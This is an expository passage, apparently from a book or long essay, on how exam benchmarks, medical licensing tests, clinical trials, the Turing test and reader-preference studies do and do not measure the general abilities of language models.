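Even so, GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the graders would have had to be wildly wrong about the essays for it to have failed. It also did much better than GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers on the same estimates. Percentiles are a slightly odd measure of bar exam performance, because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark. But OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative, and its bar exam figure was near the top of the plausible range.

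### What the exam assumes about a candidate

Suppose GPT-4 really had beaten 90% of all candidates. In a person, such a score would suggest abilities that the exam didn't test, because human abilities tend to go together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who can apply contract law to an unfamiliar dispute can probably also follow a client's story and notice what is missing from it.

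The inference also depends on how the candidate came to know the answers. Soon after GPT-4's release, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) that we assume people can't memorise vast collections of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers correctly can apply the same understanding elsewhere. She thought neither assumption was yet appropriate for AI. She later wrote in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that tests for people assume they "have not memorized large portions of the internet or thousands of books". If that assumption fails, the test may not predict a model's later success as it does a person's.

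Human candidates take the bar exam closed-book, after years of preparation in which they also argue, draft and get corrected. GPT-4 acquired nearly all of its ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions by learning to predict text. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave it, its average score was 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. Martínez says the model in effect took the bar exam open-book. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, adds that professional exams, and the bar exam especially, give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

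The amount of text GPT-4 was trained on doesn't fully explain its score, because GPT-3.5 was also trained on an enormous amount and scored near the bottom. Bar questions describe a set of facts and ask how the law applies to them, so a candidate who has memorised every rule still has to pick the right one. GPT-4 may have been better at this, or it may have remembered more cases that resembled the one in the question. Both explanations predict similar scores, so a pass barely favours one over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

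GPT-4's other results suggest that its abilities were not correlated the way a person's are. It scored at or above the 99th percentile on a semifinal exam of the US biology olympiad and on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It reached about the 89th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the college entrance test, but scored only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school math competition, which is about what guessing would earn. In English literature it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

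People who enter mathematics competitions are better at mathematics than people who take the SAT, so comparison groups matter here too. But they can't explain why GPT-4's competition score was no better than guessing. A person who did as well as GPT-4 in SAT mathematics would very probably solve more than a few of the competition problems. An employer who knew only GPT-4's bar result and judged it as they would a person with that result could have been badly wrong about its programming.

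A measure that indicates higher ability in people can even indicate lower ability in a language model. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speed. People who think quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so psychologists treat processing speed as a sign of ability. Among language models, the small ones are usually the fastest, and nobody considers them more intelligent for it.

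### Looking for exam questions in the training data

So far the worry has been general knowledge gained from reading. Contamination is a narrower problem, involving only the test questions and close copies of them.

OpenAI checked whether exam questions had appeared in the training data by matching text. For each question, it removed spaces and symbols and chose three stretches of 50 characters at random. If any of the three appeared in the training data, it counted the question as contaminated. It then scored the exam again without those questions and reported the lower score. By this method, none of the bar exam was contaminated, compared with 39% of the LSAT, the law school admission test. Removing the LSAT questions that the model had apparently seen raised its score from 163 to 169. Evidently, either exposure to a question doesn't always help or the matches were often false.

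Text matching misses paraphrased questions, as well as copies with new names and numbers if the changes fall in the stretches of text chosen for comparison. AI Snake Oil called the method "superficial and sloppy" and pointed to alternatives that measure how close two passages are in meaning. Those alternatives need a similarity threshold, however, and there is no objective way to set one.

A cleaner check is to compare older problems with newer ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included solutions only to the older problems. Horace He, a programmer, tested the model on easy problems from Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If both sets had been equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes being in the older set would have been 1 in 184,756.

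The newer problems might have been harder, even though the site rated both sets easy, so AI Snake Oil tested problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Contest problems don't become much harder in a week, so this is strong evidence that the model had memorised solutions, at least in part. Given only a problem's title, and without internet access, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from. OpenAI's published Codeforces score was not inflated by memorisation, because the company had used recent contests, and that score was very low.

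The bar exam is among the better cases by this standard. The writing tasks in the Katz study came from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended, so the model almost certainly hadn't read them or their published answers. The multiple-choice questions were official ones from earlier exams, sold through licensed dealers, and the only evidence that they weren't in the training data is the text matching. GPT-4 scored much better on the multiple-choice questions than on the writing tasks. This gap is consistent with some contamination, but equally consistent with the model being better at choosing among four answers than at writing one.

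Even an exam made of entirely new questions would not settle whether GPT-4 can do a lawyer's work. AI Snake Oil points out that bar questions resemble each other more than they resemble what lawyers do each day. Practice on thousands of old questions could therefore raise the model's score on new ones while making it only slightly more useful to a lawyer. Revision courses can have the same effect on human candidates, but they have usually been to law school first.

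### Checking that a test measures the right ability

In the term "construct validity", the construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or legal competence. Psychologists judge how well a test measures it by several kinds of evidence:

- whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability
- whether they resemble the situations in which people use it
- whether scores predict later performance
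- whether scores correlate with tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity)

Even for people, the bar exam is a poor match for legal work, because practicing lawyers don't get four answers to choose from. In 2023 there was almost no evidence on whether a language model's exam score predicted how well it would do legal work, because nobody had yet compared such scores with long records of models doing that work.

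A test can also fail by rewarding the wrong thing. Mitchell described an image classifier that was very good at recognising malignant skin tumours in photographs. Doctors had tended to put a ruler next to malignant tumours, and the classifier used the ruler as a cue, so its score, though accurate, partly measured how well it detected rulers.

Bean and colleagues examined how often the people who build language-model benchmarks guard against such failures. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 benchmarks, first using keywords and a language model, then having 29 experts read the remaining papers. Almost half of the papers that defined the ability they were testing used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Experts who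 read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are too large to be explained by differences between readers.

One of their examples shows how an exam can miss the arithmetic failures of otherwise strong models. Candidates take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. That is sensible for an exam about mathematical ideas, but a high score gives no reason to expect that a model can handle large numbers.

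The usual advice is to run more tests and see how the results relate. Freiesleben considers this kind of approach the best available way to give a word like "reasoning" a definite meaning for a model. He defends a view, dating back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, that an ability is defined by its place in a network of relations with other abilities. Reasoning, for instance, should correlate with working memory and consist of skills such as continuing a sequence or drawing a logical conclusion. Researchers should set out that network before building the test. This is easier to study in models than in people, because one model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study from September 2026, adapts the psychologists' concepts of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks.

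### A common factor in model scores

Defenders of exam scores can reasonably reply that if abilities are correlated in language models, as they are in people, then testing a few abilities gives evidence about the rest. Whether they are correlated can be checked.

Ilić and Gignac used public test results from March 2024 to compare language models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Using a statistical method called factor analysis, they found a general factor behind this pattern, much as researchers do in people.

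In its simplest form, factor analysis treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score on a test = loading × general factor + everything specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. With scores in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every test had a loading of 0.7, every pair would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the factor would account for 49% of the variation in each test. These figures are close to those for human intelligence tests.

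The equation does not identify the common factor, however. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. For language models, the obvious candidate is the number of parameters. A model with more parameters can store more facts about both history and chemistry, so scores in the two subjects would be correlated across models even if the models used nothing in common to answer the two sets of questions. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as size increased.

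The Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tested this explanation on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Ordinary factor analysis again gave one dominant factor, which appeared to be a stand-in for size. The thesis then added size to the equations as an influence on abilities, which in turn affect scores. Several more specific abilities replaced the dominant factor. This version fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the usual method of predicting performance from scale. An earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, cited by Wang and colleagues, had also found several factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

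Differences in training effort could also produce a common factor. Some developers use more text, cleaner text and more computing power than others, which would raise their models' scores on every test. Developers who want a high place on a leaderboard have reason to train their models for every test on it, and training data that contains leaked questions from one popular benchmark probably contains them from others. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise acquired through training.

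But size and training could raise scores by making models more generally intelligent. If larger models do better at everything for that reason, the factor would track size just as closely. The thesis is evidence against a single general ability among the models it covered, but those were openly available models answering short written questions, so it can't show what happens in larger models or in longer work.

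A more direct limit is that the common factor ranks models only against other models. A model that scores higher than its rivals on the bar exam will probably beat them on other written tests too, and GPT-4 did beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams OpenAI tried. But the common factor doesn't let us infer a model's rank among people on one exam from its rank among people on another. That would require models to have the same relative strengths across subjects as people do, and GPT-4's results ranged from below the 5th percentile to the 99th.

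## Medical exams compared with helping patients

Hardly any researchers had tested a language model on both the bar exam and legal work. In medicine, however, researchers have tested models on licensing questions and simulated cases, with members of the public and, since 2025, with patients at a clinic.

### Licensing questions with the answer removed

The usual benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with a pass mark of about 60%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used models of 2024 typically passed on the MedQA questions it used, and that models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6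 beat two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every evaluation, including 500 MedQA questions.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such scores depend on seeing the expected answer in the list. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of them, and the rest were dropped, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. For example, a question might describe a man who becomes breathless after a long flight, with a blood clot in the lung as the right answer. After the change, the candidate has to notice that the clot is missing and reject the other diagnoses.

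The researchers tested six models and asked each to write out its reasoning, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* After the change, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered six fewer of the 68 questions correctly, a drop of about 9 percentage points. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that ChatGPT answered 18 fewer correctly (26 points) and Meta's Llama, which was not trained as a reasoning model, answered 26 fewer (38 points).

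Sixty-eight questions is a small sample, but a difference of 20 questions between R1 and Llama is too large to attribute to chance. The reason for the drop is less certain. Rejecting every option is harder than recognising the right one, for people too, and a model that has read many exams may have learned that "none" is seldom correct. Whatever the reason, Llama's original score overstated how reliably it could work out an answer. R1's original score was much more accurate, so this weakness was already much smaller in the reasoning models of early 2025.

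Licensing questions also give the candidate all the relevant facts at once. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open in which 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, received 29 standard cases in stages. With all the information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. They did poorly at the earlier step of listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms, according to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*. Doctors need that list early because it determines which tests they order.

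### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for a randomised trial. Three doctors had written ten scenarios that could come up at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list the conditions they had considered and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The three doctors agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others, who had not seen the scenarios before, supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

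The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The 301 people in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person judged up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, without a person in between:

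| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a person | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who used their usual methods, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the people with models succeeded, those odds imply that about 47% of the control group did. People therefore did worse with the models, even though the models could identify a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

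People using a model chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right in 20% of cases. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

### How the conversations failed

Information was lost both from person to model and from model to person. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full text, but in only about 69% when a person described the case. Fewer than 35% of people's final answers included a relevant condition.

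To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One person deliberately held back symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later.

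The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after users supplied more details. Another recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the worst case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

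People had trouble picking out the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. The conditions people finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than a random pick from the suggestions. This is not surprising, because people who could tell which of two plausible diagnoses was right would have had less need to ask.

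Medical training may not solve this. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. The researchers picked out 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. A model's score on those questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used it, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. When language models played the patients instead, they did better than people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores.

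The participants were not ill but were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The models were also from 2024, before developers made heavy use of reasoning training. The researchers call their result a lower bound and say it is unclear whether better models would close or widen the gap with real users.

### MAI-DxO, a system that asks the questions

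A patient may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. Microsoft built MAI-DxO (short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) to do the same. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described an early version and the test they made for it. They took 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching, and turned each into an investigation:

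1. The system receives two or three sentences about the patient and the main complaint.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases only the findings requested.
3. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. An answer of "not available" would reveal that the test was off the track.
4. The system commits to a diagnosis. Another language model grades it against the published one, and a program adds up what the tests would have cost.

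Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses the tests that would best separate them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and diagnosed the patient correctly for $795.

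In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for a newer version of MAI-DxO. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases, compared with 36.1% for general doctors. On 325 more typical cases, taken from emergency department records, it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. These doctors could consult reference materials, unlike those in the 2025 study, who scored 20%.

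GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 points of MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over the doctors. With a short, plain prompt, it got 78.9% of the journal cases right, at an estimated $8,400 per case. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that MAI-DxO raised that score by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000.

The surrounding system helped some other models more. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, from 46.4% to nearly 69%, still well below GPT-5 alone. It raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, though on the emergency cases that model scored about 85% with or without the system, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. Microsoft says this is because gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. The panel seems most useful when a model would otherwise order tests badly or settle on a diagnosis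 too soon.

This result is good evidence for a modest version of the claim that language models could be parts of a superintelligent system, because the language model clearly does the diagnostic reasoning in a system that outperforms general doctors on these cases. But the rest of the panel is mostly the same model following different instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well language models work with other kinds of parts, such as programs that check mathematical proofs.

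Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a step towards "medical superintelligence". The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone. Cases this hard normally go to specialists or whole teams, and Microsoft tested neither. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team, and for a claim about superintelligence the fair comparison is with the team.

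### What the simulated cases leave out

Models may have memorised the answers to published cases, but this was a small concern for the 2025 version. The researchers had set aside the 56 newest cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest. Newer models need to be checked again, because the training data of a model released in April 2026 could easily include cases from 2025.

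A more serious limit is that none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. A system that always suggests a rare disease would do well on such cases but lead to many needless tests in an ordinary doctor's office.

The emergency cases are closer to routine medicine, but they are still a selected group. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that all the patients had been admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or about 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, a difference of a few points between two systems that both score above 80% means very little.

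Unlike many real patients, the gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. In Bean's trial, simulated users gave misleadingly good results even though they only had to pass on a short scenario. This kind of simulation can't show whether a real patient would have answered the question about hand sanitiser honestly. Microsoft also didn't measure treatment or patient outcomes.

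### Real patients in 2026

A study published in Science in April 2026 tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard Medical School asked the model for a diagnosis at three points between each patient's arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model never had to get the facts from them.

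Between April and November 2025, patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a Beth Israel primary care clinic first described their problem in writing, from home, to Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the conversation and the appointment. The Lancet published the results in October 2026.

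Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. With seven suggestions, though, someone else still has to do most of the choosing. In a blind comparison, the doctors' plans for what to do next were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The doctors could also examine the patients and see their full records.

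A doctor watched every conversation and could have stopped it, but no doctor had to. The supervising doctors noted one invented piece of information and clarified a medical point in five conversations. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that patients rated AMIE highly for listening and explaining. One doctor thought that mentioning lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility might have frightened a patient.

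This is the best evidence so far that a language model can interview patients, but it comes from 98 people at one clinic. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people with psychiatric problems or known pregnancies. The study provides no evidence that patients ended up healthier, or that the conversations would have been safe without a doctor watching.

Google DeepMind has also tested a newer "AI co-clinician", which uses live sound and video, in 120 simulated visits with ten doctors acting as patients. The system corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination. Experienced doctors still did better overall, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and at physical examination, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

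Microsoft plans its own hospital study at Beth Israel. According to Inc. Russia, patients who agree will receive MAI-DxO's recommendations alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare the recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### Dividing the losses between model, user and test

The simulated users in Bean's trial consulted the same three models as the people did, so their results can be used to roughly separate two causes of lost accuracy. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full scenario, compared with 60.7% for simulated users and under 34.5% for people. About 34 points were therefore lost without any human involvement, when the task was split between a simulated user with the symptoms and a model with the medical knowledge. At least another 26 points were lost when real people replaced the simulated users. These figures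 aren't exact, because simulated users behave too differently from people.

The models are mostly responsible for the 34 points, because their replies didn't request the information they needed. Users are partly responsible for the other 26, because they left out symptoms or overlooked good suggestions. Still, a doctor would get some of the blame if patients regularly went home without understanding the diagnosis. Bean and colleagues argue that a medical assistant for the public will need a doctor's skill at interviewing. AMIE's results suggest that developers can build much of that skill into a language model.

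In choosing what to do, however, the models themselves fell short. They were right only 56.3% of the time when given every fact, and simulated users did no worse, at 57.3%. AMIE's plans were also weaker than the doctors', so the problem may have persisted after the models of 2024, although AMIE had less information.

The exam is flawed in that it supplies the facts and a list of answers, so candidates never have to ask for information or persuade anyone. This matters little for human doctors, who have to learn those skills to qualify. General-purpose AI in Russell's sense would have to be able to get the facts from a worried patient, so the failures in conversation count against calling the 2024 models general-purpose AI. They matter much less for the claim that language models could be parts of a superintelligent system, because a larger system could use a model's medical knowledge and leave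 the interview to another part or to a nurse.

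## The Turing test and fluent prose

A conversation in Bean's medical trial succeeded only if it helped the person having it. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an easier standard, which requires only that a machine pass for a human in conversation. Language models now meet that standard, and readers often prefer their prose to that of trained writers.

### Turing's imitation game

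Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. He started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman. He then asked whether a computer could play the man's part satisfactorily, with a human as the other player. Appearance and voice don't affect the result because the interrogator sees only written messages.

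Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads Turing's imitation game as a way to decide when people would treat a machine as intelligent. Turing did not say that winning the game would make a machine intelligent. He expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He also predicted that an average interrogator would by then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

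Turing thought good questions could reveal understanding. He compared the game to an oral exam, which tests whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Only aggressive probing is much like an oral exam.

### How a persona changed GPT-4.5's score

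Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, released their Turing test study in 2025 and published it in a journal the next year. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 people online, and randomly assigned each to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new people and 15-minute conversations.

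Some models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

| System | Instructions | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
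| LLaMa-3.1-405B | plain | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 21% | not tested |

A judge who can't tell the person from the machine will pick the machine half the time, so 50% is a natural pass mark. GPT-4.5 exceeded it, with judges choosing the real person only 27% of the time. The same university's 2023 test had no such obvious pass mark because each judge talked to one party at a time. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* reports that GPT-4 passed as human in 41% of those games and real people in only 63%, since suspicious judges often took a person for a machine. Turing's own prediction set a lower mark, a 30% rate of wrong identifications, and in 2025 both leading models exceeded it even without a persona.

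The persona made more difference than anything else in the experiment. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time without the persona and 73% of the time with it. The model's parameters were the same under both sets of instructions, and so was whatever general intelligence it had, so the difference is due to manner.

At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, a 1960s program that spots key words and turns a person's statements back into questions. GPT-4o would score higher than ELIZA on a good intelligence test, since it could name a relevant medical condition in 95% of Bean's scenarios.

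Still, a prompt can only bring out an ability the model already has, and no persona would get ELIZA to 73%. To stay in character for 15 minutes while answering unscripted questions, a model must keep track of what it has said and respond relevantly. The result is therefore excellent evidence that modern chatbots are not just larger ELIZAs. It is much weaker evidence of general ability rather than skilled mimicry, because a skilled mimic would also do well.

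Most judges didn't probe very hard and made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose whoever made typing errors or didn't know something. Turing foresaw part of this when he wrote that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Evidence that AGI has arrived would have to come from a version in which specialists ask the questions and typing errors don't help, though some people already cite this result.

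François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests, told Communications of the ACM that such results show only that language models are good at using language. That seems right, but he also said the models are "100% about memorization", a much stronger claim that no Turing test could establish.

### Readers who chose the model's prose

Literary fiction is supposed to be harder to write than small talk. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers and models were given the same brief, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an account of what should happen.

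The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, producing a separate model for each. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise what happened in each passage. Each model learned to turn the summaries back into its author's passages. The researchers left the passages on which the writing tasks were based out of the training data.

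Two groups of readers compared the results in pairs without knowing the sources. One consisted of the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the other of 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model:

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
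| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If p is the share of choices that went to the model, their ratio is (p ÷ (1 − p))², so the 1.87 they give for trained writers' judgments of the quality of the fine-tuned model's writing corresponds to 58%. The upper two rows use the same conversion.

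Fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author, moved the trained writers from clearly disliking the model's prose to mildly preferring it. As with the persona, the verdict reversed because the model's manner changed. There is no reason to expect training on one novelist's books to make GPT-4o better at planning or science. The training mostly removed a recognisable style. A program that detects AI writing caught 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the writers' dislike of the prompted ones.

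The two groups also valued different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave in this experiment, using an earlier panel of 131 general readers. Those readers mostly praised flow and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters and the effects of particular images or sentence structures. The writers also agreed with one another far more about the quality of the fine-tuned passages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the general readers. Because the general readers barely agreed, their 70% preference shows which kind of prose is more popular overall but is a poor measure of how good any one passage is.

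The human competitors were younger writers imitating Atwood or Han, and imitation suits a model trained to continue text in the style of what came before. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) compared two ChatGPT stories with one by a master, Alberto Moravia. Readers slightly preferred the ChatGPT stories, but the study had only 20 readers and used only one Moravia story.

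Short passages also hide some of the weaknesses of AI writing. A study of more than 50,000 AI-written stories found that they over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-thread plots, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. Neither fault shows much in 450 words. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave keen readers 8,000-word book excerpts in both human and AI translations. On close reading, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (about 68%). The study's automatic measures, including language models used as judges, all scored the AI translations higher, so replacing human judges with automatic ones doesn't solve the problem.

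### Why fluent text suggests a mind

Russell said in 2023 that people can't help seeing a mind behind grammatical text. In a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, heavier users of ChatGPT were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. Using ChatGPT may create that impression, or people who already have it may use ChatGPT more. An experiment described by the Uehiro Oxford Institute helps distinguish between these explanations. Reading ChatGPT transcripts increased participants' tendency to see it as humanlike, even though researchers had told them that a language model wrote the transcripts.

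The cues that produce this impression have little to do with competence. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious. Phrases such as "I might be wrong" have the same effect, according to the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The review also mentions the Google engineer who declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient in 2022, so even people with technical training can evidently form this impression.

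*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing consciousness to a model from attributing intelligence to it. Someone may think a chatbot has feelings and also think it is not very intelligent. But fluency also affects judgements of ability. The 2026 review *The Embodied Hijack* reports that users take fluent output as evidence of understanding even when the model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise.

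Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, sketch an evolutionary explanation for anthropomorphism. An ancestor who heard rustling leaves was safer assuming a lion than assuming wind, so people may have inherited a tendency to detect agents where there are none. This is plausible but hard to test, and a simpler explanation would be enough. Until a few years ago, nearly every coherent page anyone read came from a person. People therefore had a lifetime of evidence for inferring a mind from prose, and they still make that inference although it is no longer reliable.

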